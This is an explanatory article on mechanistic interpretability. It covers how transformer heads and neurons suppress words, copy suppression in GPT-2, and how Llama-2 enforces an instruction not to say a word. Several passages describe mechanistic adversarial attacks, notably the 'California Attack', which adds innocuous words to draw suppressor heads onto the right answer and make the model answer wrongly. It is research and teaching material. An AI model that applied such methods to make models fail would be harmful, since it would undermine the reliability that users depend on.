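# Adversarial attacks on language models built from their word-suppression components

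## What does it mean for part of a language model to suppress a word?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some parts of the network raise the probability of a given token and others lower it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network through the computations of such parts. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces how Llama-2, a family of chat models from Meta, obeys an order not to say a certain word. The researchers found that some of the parts that suppress the word follow faulty rules, and they used one of those rules to make the model get an easy question wrong.

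### How a transformer reaches its prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the existing one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it as a shared memory to which every layer adds.

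Addition makes it possible to take a prediction apart. At the last position of the prompt, the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, one for each component. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 heads; add 32 MLPs and the initial embedding, and the total is 1,057 components. Write r₁ to r₁₀₅₇ for their vectors. The model's prediction is then

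probabilities = softmax( U · norm( r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₅₇ ) )

Here "norm" rescales the sum to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, U, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the rescaled sum by U gives each token a raw score, called its logit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to one.

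Without normalisation, a component's share of the logit for "California" would be the product of the component's vector with California's vector in U. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this share the direct logit attribution. Llama-2 normalises by dividing by the root mean square of the whole vector, so the scaling of each share depends on all the components together. Researchers can hold that factor at its value in the actual run, and then the shares add up again. A bigger complication is that later components take the output of earlier ones as input. A head in layer 18 affects the prediction directly, through its own vector in the final sum, and indirectly, through whatever it changes in layers 19 to 32. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly calls the additive picture schematic, since attention and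 MLPs both contain non-linear steps.

An attention head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (query-key) compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to one. Its OV circuit (output-value) multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, and this decides what the head writes if it attends there. The head's output is the weighted sum:

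output = a₁·(x₁W) + a₂·(x₂W) + …

where the a's are attention weights from the QK circuit, the x's are the vectors in the residual stream (after normalisation) and W is the OV matrix. A head with 60% of its attention on "California" adds 0.6 times whatever its OV circuit writes for that token, plus smaller amounts for the rest.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on the OV circuit. In a small one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, meaning they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. A head that suppresses lowers that probability, but its attention pattern may look the same, so attention alone is poor evidence of which effect a head has. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a given word and measured where its heads attended. The forbidden word drew more attention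 than the words "Do not" in 90% of the cases where the model broke the ban and in 93% of the cases where it obeyed.

MLPs can also lower a word's logit. Each neuron in an MLP responds to some pattern in the current vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. If that fixed vector points away from California's direction in U, the neuron lowers California's logit when it is active.

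### Subtracting 3 from one logit

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, California, Nevada and Oregon, and its prompt is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Together, all its components but one give California a logit of 4, Nevada 2 and Oregon 1. The remaining component is a head that subtracts 3 from California's logit and doesn't change the other two.

| Token | Logit without the head | Probability | Logit with the head | Probability |
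|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4 | 84.4% | 1 | 21.2% |
| Nevada | 2 | 11.4% | 2 | 57.6% |
| Oregon | 1 | 4.2% | 1 | 21.2% |

The model now answers "Nevada", although no component raised Nevada's score. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so the probability that California loses goes to the other two words, and the ratio between them stays the same.

A negative number in a logit attribution does not by itself show that a component makes a word less likely. A head that subtracted 3 from all three logits would change no probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. California's probability can also fall while its own logit stays the same. Raising Nevada's logit from 2 to 5 in the first column lowers California's probability from 84.4% to 26.5%.

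Wang and colleagues measure such changes in log-odds. The odds of a token with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Their reason is that plain probabilities hide large effects near 0 and 1. A move from 99% to 99.9999% looks like nothing, less than one percentage point. In odds it is a move from 99 to 1 up to 999,999 to 1, or from about 2 to about 6 in base-10 log-odds, and to produce it a model has to raise the token's logit by 9.22 with all the others fixed. Taking the logarithm of the probability helps only near zero; near one, the same move registers as a mere 0.01 in natural logarithms. (Their appendix also puts a fall from 1% to 0.00001% at about 4 in base-10 log-odds. That is a slip. The fall is about 5, and the true mirror image of the first case is 1% to 0.0001%.)

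Rana's results show how measuring suppression without log-odds can mislead. Rana reports suppression as a word's probability without the ban minus its probability with it. Where the ban worked, the average drop was 0.90 for words that started at 80% or more, and 0.02 for words that started below 20%. A word that starts near zero has almost no probability to lose, so the 45-fold difference in drops doesn't mean the push was 45 times as strong.

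Log-odds also fit the way the model computes. Let x be a token's logit and S the sum of e to the power of every other logit. Then

p = eˣ / (eˣ + S), so p/(1−p) = eˣ / S, and the log-odds are x − ln S.

Adding c to x while keeping the other logits fixed therefore shifts the token's log-odds by exactly c, whatever its starting probability. These log-odds are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one base-10 unit is about 2.3 nats. In the three-word example, California's log-odds fall by exactly 3 nats, from 1.69 to −1.31.

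The difference between a token's log-odds in two conditions is a log Bayes factor. By Bayes' rule, if a piece of evidence has probability a when a claim is true and b when it is false, observing it adds log(a/b) to the claim's log-odds, and the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up. Wang and colleagues treat each component as a piece of evidence about the next token. The analogy is loose, because in their measurements the components of Llama-2 together lowered the right answer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

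### Pushing a word down, or no longer holding it up

A suppression component is a component whose output lowers the log-odds of a given token compared with a stated control. The control is necessary because a head's output nearly always has some effect on the token's log-odds. Wang and colleagues use pairs of prompts that ask for the same fact but forbid different words. For example, a competing prompt asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and forbids "California". The matching noncompeting prompt, which serves as the control, asks the same question but forbids a different word, such as "Florida".

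First-order patching measures this effect. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of the model with its value from another run. It takes a run on the noncompeting prompt, replaces one component's vector with the vector that component produced on the competing prompt, and recomputes the log-odds of "California". The component's score is the average change over many pairs of prompts, and a large negative score marks a candidate suppressor. The replacement affects only the final sum, so later components do not react to it and the score leaves out every indirect effect.

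Ablation measures what changes when a component's contribution is removed, either by setting its vector to zero or by replacing it with an average or a value from another prompt. Suppose a head lowers California's logit by 1 whichever word the prompt forbids. Zeroing the head's output raises that logit, so the head seems to suppress the word. But patching the output between the two prompts changes nothing, so the head plays no direct part in obeying the ban. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one and hide how much it contributed.

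The choice of control matters as much as the choice of method. Rana's control prompt contains no ban, so his comparison mixes the effect of banning this particular word with the effect of having any ban. Wang and colleagues' control removes that problem. But neither control mentions the word without forbidding it, so neither separates the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it. The attack on Llama-2 exploits the difference between these two effects.

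Patching scores also fail to distinguish active suppression from withdrawn support. Suppose one head adds 2 to California's logit under the control and 0 under the ban, while another adds 0 under the control and −2 under the ban. With the other logits fixed, both get a score of −2, but the first head has only stopped promoting the word, while the second pushes it down. The term "suppression component" is best kept for parts that actively push a word down, so a patching score needs a second check on what the component writes. Wang and colleagues made such a check on the OV circuits of their heads.

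Published work does not always distinguish suppression from withdrawn support. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT and other models. When Gemma changed its answer, the attention of one head in layer 31 to the words that lead to the original answer (here "Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. In the question without "not", that head's output supports "Madrid". When the researchers restored what such heads had drawn from those words, the preference for the original answer rose again. They call the mechanism suppression, but they describe withdrawn support. They also found MLP neurons that promote a rival such as "Paris", which lowers Madrid's log-odds in another way, as raising Nevada does in the example above.

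Rana's measurements look more like active suppression. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts where the forbidden word started with a probability of at least 80%, attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed the ban and by 0.8 when it broke it. The MLP in the same layer raised the logit by 9.7 and 12.4, respectively. These figures are contributions to a single logit, and any part that is added equally to every token's logit doesn't affect the prediction, so the signs are more informative than the sizes.

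If a head makes whatever word it attends to less likely, an attacker can do damage by drawing its attention to the wrong word. To exploit withdrawn support, the attacker would instead have to draw a head's attention away from the words it needs.

### Attacks designed from a claim about the parts

An adversarial input is one that someone designs to make a model fail, often by changing it in a way that doesn't affect the right answer. An attacker can find one by trial and error, varying the wording and keeping whatever breaks the model. The attacker then learns that the model is fragile without learning why.

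In a mechanistic adversarial attack, the attacker makes a claim about the model's internal parts, works out an input that should make those parts produce an error, and then tries it. Elhage and colleagues gave an early hint that this could work when they identified likely errors directly from the weights of their one-layer models. A single head that makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after the word "keep" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because the QK and OV circuits cannot represent the three-way combination. They listed such bugs but did not turn them into attacks. Wang and colleagues did build an attack, by searching for words that Llama-2's suppressor heads attend to even when the prompt does not ban them. In their California Attack, adding two innocuous words to the prompt spoils the model's answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

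Such an attack also tests the claim behind it. The claim has three parts: the head's QK circuit attends to the word even when the prompt hasn't forbidden it, the OV circuit lowers the score of whatever the head attends to, and the drop is big enough to matter after every other component has contributed. In the three-word example California leads Nevada by 2, so a head that subtracts 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged even though it behaves as claimed. A failed attack may therefore refute only the third part. A successful attack supports all three parts but does not prove them, because the two extra words reach every head in the model and another component may have caused the damage. To check, a researcher can replace the suspected head's output in the attacked run with its output from the original prompt and see whether "California" recovers.

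## Why do models contain parts that lower the probability of words?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. At each position its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Because probabilities sum to 1, a component that lowers the probability of wrong tokens can reduce the loss just as well as one that raises the probability of the right token. This does not explain why a model would promote a word in one layer and suppress it in a later one.

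The best-explained component of this kind is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, so L10H7 is in the second-to-last layer. McDougall and colleagues call it a negative head, meaning one that mainly reduces the probability of particular next tokens. They argue that its main role is copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

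### Copy suppression in L10H7

Their opening example is the sentence "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers predict a repeat of "love", which adds a vector pointing towards "love" to the residual stream at "and". L10H7's QK circuit matches that vector against the earlier positions, so the head attends back to "love". Its OV circuit then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which shifts some of its probability to "war".

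The head acts mostly where the model is about to copy an earlier word. In a text that begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", it lowers the probability of a third "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely. Lowering the probability of every word that has already appeared would make the model's predictions much worse, because words in real text repeat all the time.

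To see how typical such cases are, the researchers sampled from the 5% of web-text predictions that L10H7 affected most. These predictions account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. A case counted as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten most likely next tokens before L10H7 acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it suppressed most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

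### What the percentages measure

McDougall and colleagues also ran a more general test using the weights of L10H7's OV circuit. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most lowered in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes the logit of a closely related word falls most. For example, attention to "prisons" mainly lowers "prison".

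The QK circuit can be written as a grid of attention scores, with a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token the head might attend to. In 95.72% of the rows, the largest score lies on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, so a prediction of "love" draws the head to "love" more strongly than to any other token. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so the pattern could just reflect the similarity of a vector to itself. The researchers checked this by putting embedded tokens in the rows instead of predicted ones, and the diagonal stood out much less.

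Neither figure shows how much of the head's work on real text the description captures. For that, the researchers stripped the head down. They kept its output only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from this output they kept only the part that directly lowers the attended token. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

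effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head replaced by its average)

Averaged over the web text, the result was 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output.

This test uses the head's own attention weights, so it mostly checks what the head does once it attends. The researchers also tried to recompute the attention from the predicted tokens alone. That preserved only 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related words and fitted a correction for each token. Something else in the residual stream also affects the head's attention, and they don't know what it represents. They can therefore describe what the head outputs much better than what triggers it, and an attacker who can only change the text has to control the head through its trigger.

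The KL divergence also does not distinguish changes that improve a prediction from changes that worsen it. L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but it worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves.

### The same rule in other tasks

Researchers had already found L10H7 while studying a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that introduces two people, say Mary and John, and then has John hand something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In GPT-2 Small, three heads known as name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so the researchers named them negative name movers. On this task alone, they look like a defect. Copy suppression explains their behavior. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the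 negative heads lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal from the name movers with one from other prompts, the negative heads attended almost equally to the two names.

Whether the rule helps or hurts depends on what the earlier layers predict. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same task in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. In these models, the copy suppression heads improve the answer. The earlier layers already make both names strong candidates, and the heads lower the probability of the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

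Anti-induction heads also fit this explanation. If a text contains A, then B, and later A again, an induction head raises the probability of B, whereas an anti-induction head lowers it. Of the heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 ranks first on both a test of anti-induction and a test of copy suppression with names. The anti-induction test uses repeated sequences of random tokens, so a rule about names or grammar cannot explain the result.

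*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reinterprets two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that an earlier study had described as supporting factual recall. The prompts state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by five increased GPT-2 Small's true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000 prompts.

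They then put the true answer where the falsehood had been and boosted attention to it in the same way. The model gave the right answer less than 90% of the time with attention multiplied by five, and less than 70% with attention multiplied by ten. The boost should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only false statements, so the heads lower the probability of a copied word whether or not it is true. More attention to a correct answer can therefore make the model less likely to give it, although a tenfold boost is artificial and ordinary prompts may never produce anything like it. The California Attack relies on the same weakness in a different set of heads.

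### Suppression neurons

MLP layers contain their own suppressors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. The researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it would raise or lower. Suppression neurons lower a small group of related tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One, for example, lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis.

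These neurons cluster at the end of the network. Neurons that promote groups of tokens become increasingly common from about the middle layer onwards, but in the last layers the balance shifts abruptly towards neurons that suppress them. All five copies show this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely show it too.

Suppression neurons are far more active when one of the tokens they make less likely comes next. A neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year. The researchers guess that it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that its output combines with that of neurons that promote years to give a better calibrated estimate. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) If so, a suppression neuron often lowers the probability of the right answer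 in individual cases, much as the negative name movers do.

The same study found another way for a model to become less confident, one that doesn't single out any word. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has a large output vector that barely aligns with any token's direction. When the neuron is active, the final vector grows and the normalisation step shrinks everything else in it. The probabilities become more even, but their ranking stays largely the same.

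### Self-repair and misleading ablations

Negative heads also make it harder to measure what other components do. Suppose the name movers add 4 to Mary's lead over John, the negative heads subtract 2, and nothing else affects it, so Mary leads by 2. If a researcher removes the name movers, the earlier layers no longer predict "Mary", so the negative heads have nothing to suppress and their −2 disappears too. The lead falls from 2 to 0, which makes the name movers' contribution look like 2 instead of 4.

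McDougall and colleagues measured this kind of self-repair in GPT-2 Small. They removed the three name movers and recorded how much each later component contributed to the correct name's lead before and after the removal. A component's share of the self-repair is the change in its contribution divided by the total change across all later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. Backup heads also contribute, but in a different way. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and raise its logit.

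Negative heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the word it would have suppressed is still a strong prediction at L11H10, which then suppresses it more. Ablating L10H7 therefore understates its role. First-order patching avoids this problem, but it can't show how the model would behave without the component.

Researchers who look only for components that help with a task will miss negative heads. Because these heads lower the probability of the correct answer, missing them is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a model's mistakes.

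### Three theories of why negative heads form

A head's function in a finished model may differ from the reason it formed. McDougall and colleagues make this point and offer three theories, which they label speculative.

The first theory is that negative heads prevent overconfidence. Suppose a model raises a token's probability from 99% to 99.9%. The loss falls by 0.009 if the token is right, but rises by 2.3 if it is wrong, because the probability left for all the other tokens shrinks tenfold. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong less than about once in 255 cases. L10H7 supports the theory because it spreads probability over more tokens and makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most heads do the reverse. (The researchers also write in their appendix that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which cannot be right if the head reduces confidence.)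 But a model has other ways to reduce its confidence, as the neuron in GPT-2 Medium shows, and overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the head targets repeated words.

A third theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear once they have appeared already, so early heads may learn to copy them, and later heads may learn to undo the copying where it goes wrong. This theory fits the "love" example and the fact that L10H7 doesn't suppress many function words, since seeing "of" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again. But the other two theories can also explain that exception, because function words tend to have short vectors in the unembedding matrix, which could make the model less confident in them and less likely to repeat them.

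The last theory is that negative heads cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from tied embeddings. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so the vector that enters the model for "love" already points towards predicting "love". However, Pythia uses separate matrices and still shows copy suppression, though in a weaker form. Negative heads can therefore form without tied embeddings, but tying may strengthen them.

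### Copying comes first in training

One way to test these theories is to examine copies of a model saved while its negative heads were forming. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this for the indirect-object task in *Copying Before Suppression*. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, which is below chance, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this phase.

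Copying heads are part of the cause. The researchers found that 21 of the model's 144 heads harmed the answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats raised the correct name's logit by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's. To test whether the heads copy, the researchers changed which name they read at its first mention, and the heads' support moved to the new name.

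They also looked back through training at the head that most lowers the repeated name's probability in the finished model. The last column of the table shows how far this head's output points towards the repeated name in the unembedding matrix. A negative value means the head lowers the name's probability.

| Training step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Output in that name's direction |
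|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.220 |

At step 2,000 the head does almost nothing, and a thousand steps later it attends mainly to the repeated name. Multiplying the head's output by 16 at step 2,000 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the early head is not just a weak version of the later one. When Dahiya and Blondin instead gave the step-2,000 model the finished head's weights, accuracy rose to 68.7%. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and finished models in the correct name's lead. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 41% in one with 1 billion. So the rest of the early model already supplies much of what a suppressor needs before the suppressor itself has developed.

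Steps 2,000 and 3,000 correspond to roughly 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, which is compatible with the results of Tigges and colleagues. They found that name movers in Pythia emerge after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training and that copy suppression heads emerge on the same timescale.

Naive copying fits this order best of the three theories. The tied-embedding theory is the weakest general explanation because the whole sequence occurs in models with untied embeddings. Suppression was similarly delayed in two GPT-2 models with tied embeddings, where the component that became the suppressor had almost no effect at step 1,500 but a large one by the end of training.

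The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, against 1.2% for the correct name. That is far below the level at which more confidence stops helping, so it is evidence against the narrow version of the theory, that suppressors form to restrain near-certain predictions. The evidence is weak, though, because the model learns from ordinary text, where copying may produce far more confident mistakes than it does on these test sentences. A probability of 2.4% is also still too high for a name that is almost never the right continuation, which fits a broader version of the theory, that suppressors correct any inflated probability. But that version is hard to distinguish from the naive copying explanation.

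There is less evidence about how suppression neurons develop. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that neurons shared between separately trained models become more common during training, especially in deeper layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that almost all such neurons in the later layers promote tokens, suppress them, or do both. These findings suggest that suppression neurons increase during training, but they don't establish whether suppression develops after promotion in neurons too.

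Even for attention heads, the order of events does not prove that copying causes suppression. Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressor by its effect on a single task, so it may not follow the same general rule as L10H7. They also note that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated word a candidate, or that the model may happen to learn the two skills in that order because of its training data. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the data, or interfering with copying during training, and checking whether suppression still develops.

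## Which parts of Llama-2 enforce a ban on a word?

Copy suppression can operate on any text in which a predicted word has already appeared. Obeying an order not to say a word looks harder, because the model has to read the order and then apply it while writing its answer. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-2 that do this. Most of their results concern Llama-2-7b-chat, the smallest model in the family. Miles Wang, a member of the team, explains in a course report that they chose it because it does well on such tasks, has public weights and needs little compute. They had first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older, smaller model, to follow instructions, but couldn't get reliable results from it.

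### The forbidden fact task

Every prompt follows the same template. The system message tells the model that it is an obedient assistant who answers truthfully in a single word, and forbids it from saying a certain word. The user's message is an unfinished statement for the model to complete, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of".

Wang and colleagues made a dataset of 2,634 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements built to test methods of editing a model's knowledge. The prompts have two versions that differ only in the forbidden word. The competing version forbids the correct answer, such as "California", so the model must either break the ban or answer falsely. The noncompeting version forbids a wrong answer, such as "Florida", so the model can obey the ban and still answer truthfully.

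Forbidding the right answer changes its base-10 log-odds by −3.055 on average, which divides the odds by about 1,135. The model would have to lower the answer's logit by about 7.03 to get the same effect without changing any other logit. The table shows how a cut of this size changes different starting probabilities.

| Probability of the right answer when another word is forbidden | Probability after an average cut |
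|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

So even if a ban cuts the odds of the correct word a thousandfold, the model may still output that word when its probability was close to 1 without the ban.

According to the course report, the researchers also filtered the data, keeping only facts that the model recalled correctly in the first place and on which the ban had a significant suppression effect. The first filter is reasonable, since a model can't suppress an answer it doesn't know. The second selects prompts by the outcome that the study measures. It removes facts on which the ban hardly worked, so the average of −3.055 probably overstates what a ban does to facts in general. For the same reason, the dataset is a poor guide to how often Llama-2 obeys the ban.

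The filter is less of a problem for the study's main purpose, which is to find out how suppression works when it succeeds. But it could still make some components look more reliable than they are. Suppose a head suppresses "California" but fails to suppress a hundred other answers, and the model gives those answers as a result. The filter would remove many of these failures before the head is scored.

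### Scoring one component at a time

Wang and colleagues scored each of the model's 1,057 components by first-order patching. For component i, the score is

score(i) = average of [ LO( rᵢ(competing) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(noncompeting) ) − LO( Σⱼ rⱼ(noncompeting) ) ]

Here rⱼ(noncompeting) is the vector that component j adds at the last position of the noncompeting prompt, and rᵢ(competing) is the vector that component i adds at the last position of the competing prompt. LO rescales the sum, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, applies softmax and returns the log-odds of the right answer.

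The second LO term is the model's ordinary result when the prompt forbids "Florida". The first comes from a hybrid that never occurs in a normal run, with 1,056 vectors from the "Florida" prompt and one from the "California" prompt. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the effect of that single replacement, which is then averaged over the pairs of prompts. If the replacement lowers California's logit by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the pair contributes −1 in nats, or −0.43 in base 10.

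A shorter form makes it easier to see what the score measures. Let s be the sum of all the vectors in the noncompeting run, and let dᵢ be the difference rᵢ(competing) − rᵢ(noncompeting). Then

score(i) = average of [ LO( s + dᵢ ) − LO( s ) ]

Only the difference dᵢ matters, so the initial embedding has to score zero. Both prompts end with the same token, and its embedding is the same in each. (Llama-2 handles word order inside its attention heads, so the embedding carries no information about position.)

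Replacing all 1,057 vectors at once changes the sum to s + d₁ + … + d₁₀₅₇, which is exactly the final vector of the competing run. This reproduces the whole average effect of −3.055 by construction. The researchers had to find out how few components are needed to reproduce it.

The score measures only a part's direct effect on the prediction. If an MLP at the last position makes "California" less likely because of the ban, some head must first have copied information about the forbidden word to that position. First-order patching misses that head unless it also changes the prediction directly. The ranking therefore lists the parts that carry out the last step of suppression, and may omit parts that read the ban and pass it on.

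### How 35 components can be enough

Wang and colleagues ranked the components by their scores and patched them jointly, starting with the strongest suppressors. Patching the top 35, which are 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs, was enough to reproduce the full suppression.

That is 3.3% of the components, and the effect is spread so widely among them that no single one comes close to enforcing the ban alone. In an earlier analysis that needed 41 components, the course report attributes about 80% of the effect to the top 15. If the effects added up to 3.055, each of those 15 would cut the odds of the right answer by 31% on average, and each of the other 26 by 5%.

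The list also includes a larger share of the MLPs (7 of 32, or 22%) than of the heads (2.7%). This doesn't show that MLPs specialise in suppression. An MLP in this model has dozens of times as many weights as a head, so it can do more things at once, and suppressing the forbidden word may be just one of them. The course report also raises doubts about whether heads and MLPs are the right units to divide the model into.

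The other 1,022 components also have effects, but these must roughly cancel out once the top 35 are patched, because patching all 1,057 has the same total effect as patching those 35. Some of the others make the right answer even less likely, and some make it more likely. The comparison uses averages, so the same 35 components may explain too much of the suppression on one prompt and too little on another.

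### Why the separate effects do not add up

The effects that Wang and colleagues measured separately for the 35 components add up to less than the components' joint effect.

The discrepancy has to come from LO, which turns the summed vector into log-odds and has two non-linear steps. The vectors add up exactly, and first-order patching leaves out reactions by later components, such as self-repair.

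One is softmax. In the earlier three-word example, California has a logit of 4, Nevada 2 and Oregon 1. If two components each add 2 to Oregon's logit, either one alone lowers California's log-odds by 1 nat, but together they lower them by 2.74 nats, more than the sum of their separate effects. Oregon starts as the weakest word, so the first increase has a limited effect on California's log-odds. That increase makes Oregon the strongest rival, so the second lowers them much more.

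If each component had instead lowered California's own logit by 2, the effects would have added exactly. Softmax therefore produces a gap only through changes to the rival words' logits.

The other step is normalisation. A patch that changes the length of the final vector rescales every logit, including those it doesn't otherwise affect. The scale is different for each single patch and for the joint patch, so the joint effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of the single effects, depending on the vectors.

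For this reason, a component's score depends on the other vectors present when it is measured. A score of −0.2 means the component lowers the log-odds by 0.2 when every other vector comes from the noncompeting run. Its effect might be larger once the strongest suppressors are in place. The ranking is a good way to find candidates, but the scores are not fixed shares of a total.

### Components that promote the forbidden word

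Some components have positive scores, meaning they make the right answer more likely when the prompt forbids that answer than when it forbids another word. The researchers called them "Waluigi components" after the Waluigi effect, a conjecture that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the opposite property.

The name "Waluigi component" suggests that part of the model works against its instructions. One of the researchers who explained copy suppression objected to this reading in a forum discussion of the study. Their own work had shown that heads that seem to oppose a task may instead be adjusting the model's confidence in general. Similarly, a Waluigi component might raise the forbidden word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% but be unable to make the model say it.

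Log-odds can make a negligible change in probability look large. A rise in the banned word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% leaves the model's answer unchanged, but it adds 2 in base-10 log-odds, about as much as a rise from 50% to 99%. A large positive score therefore can't show whether a component could make the model disobey.

The effect of these components depends on how probable the forbidden word is before they act. If it has almost no chance, raising its probability is harmless. But an average ban lowers an answer that started at 99.9% to 47%, where even a small increase can decide the model's output. The two readings also imply different behavior on ordinary text. If the components only correct the model's confidence, they should also raise other very unlikely words, including in prompts without a ban.

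A more basic ambiguity is that a positive score may mean either that a component promotes the forbidden word or that it has stopped suppressing it, just as a negative score may reflect suppression or withdrawn support. Only examining what the component writes can distinguish the two.

### Larger models need about as many components

Wang and colleagues repeated the count on the two larger Llama-2 chat models. They needed 36 components for the 13B model and 34 for the 70B model, even though the ban had a stronger effect on both than on the 7B model.

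The course report incorrectly gives 10,570 components for Llama-2-70B. According to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), the model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Its 5,120 heads, 80 MLPs and initial embedding add up to 5,201 components. The figure of 10,570 is exactly ten times 1,057, the count for the 7B model, so it looks as if someone scaled the number of components with the number of parameters.

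Llama-2 70B has about ten times as many weights as the 7B model but only five times as many attention heads. It has 2.5 times as many layers, with twice as many heads in each. Its residual stream is also twice as wide, at 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of that width, so each layer has about four times as many weights.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first-generation LLaMA-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each. If Llama-2 13B has the same shape, it has 1,641 components.

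| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total components | 1,057 | 1,641 | 5,201 |
| Average change in log-odds (base 10) | −3.055 | −4.26 | −3.78 |
| Components needed, in the later paper | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| Share of all components | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Components needed, in the course report | 41 | 37 | 38 |

The corrected total weakens the contrast that the course report draws, but the report's conclusion still holds, because the number of components needed hardly changes while the total grows fivefold. The report suggests that larger models gain abilities by adding circuits (groups of components that work together on one task), and that existing circuits don't get much bigger.

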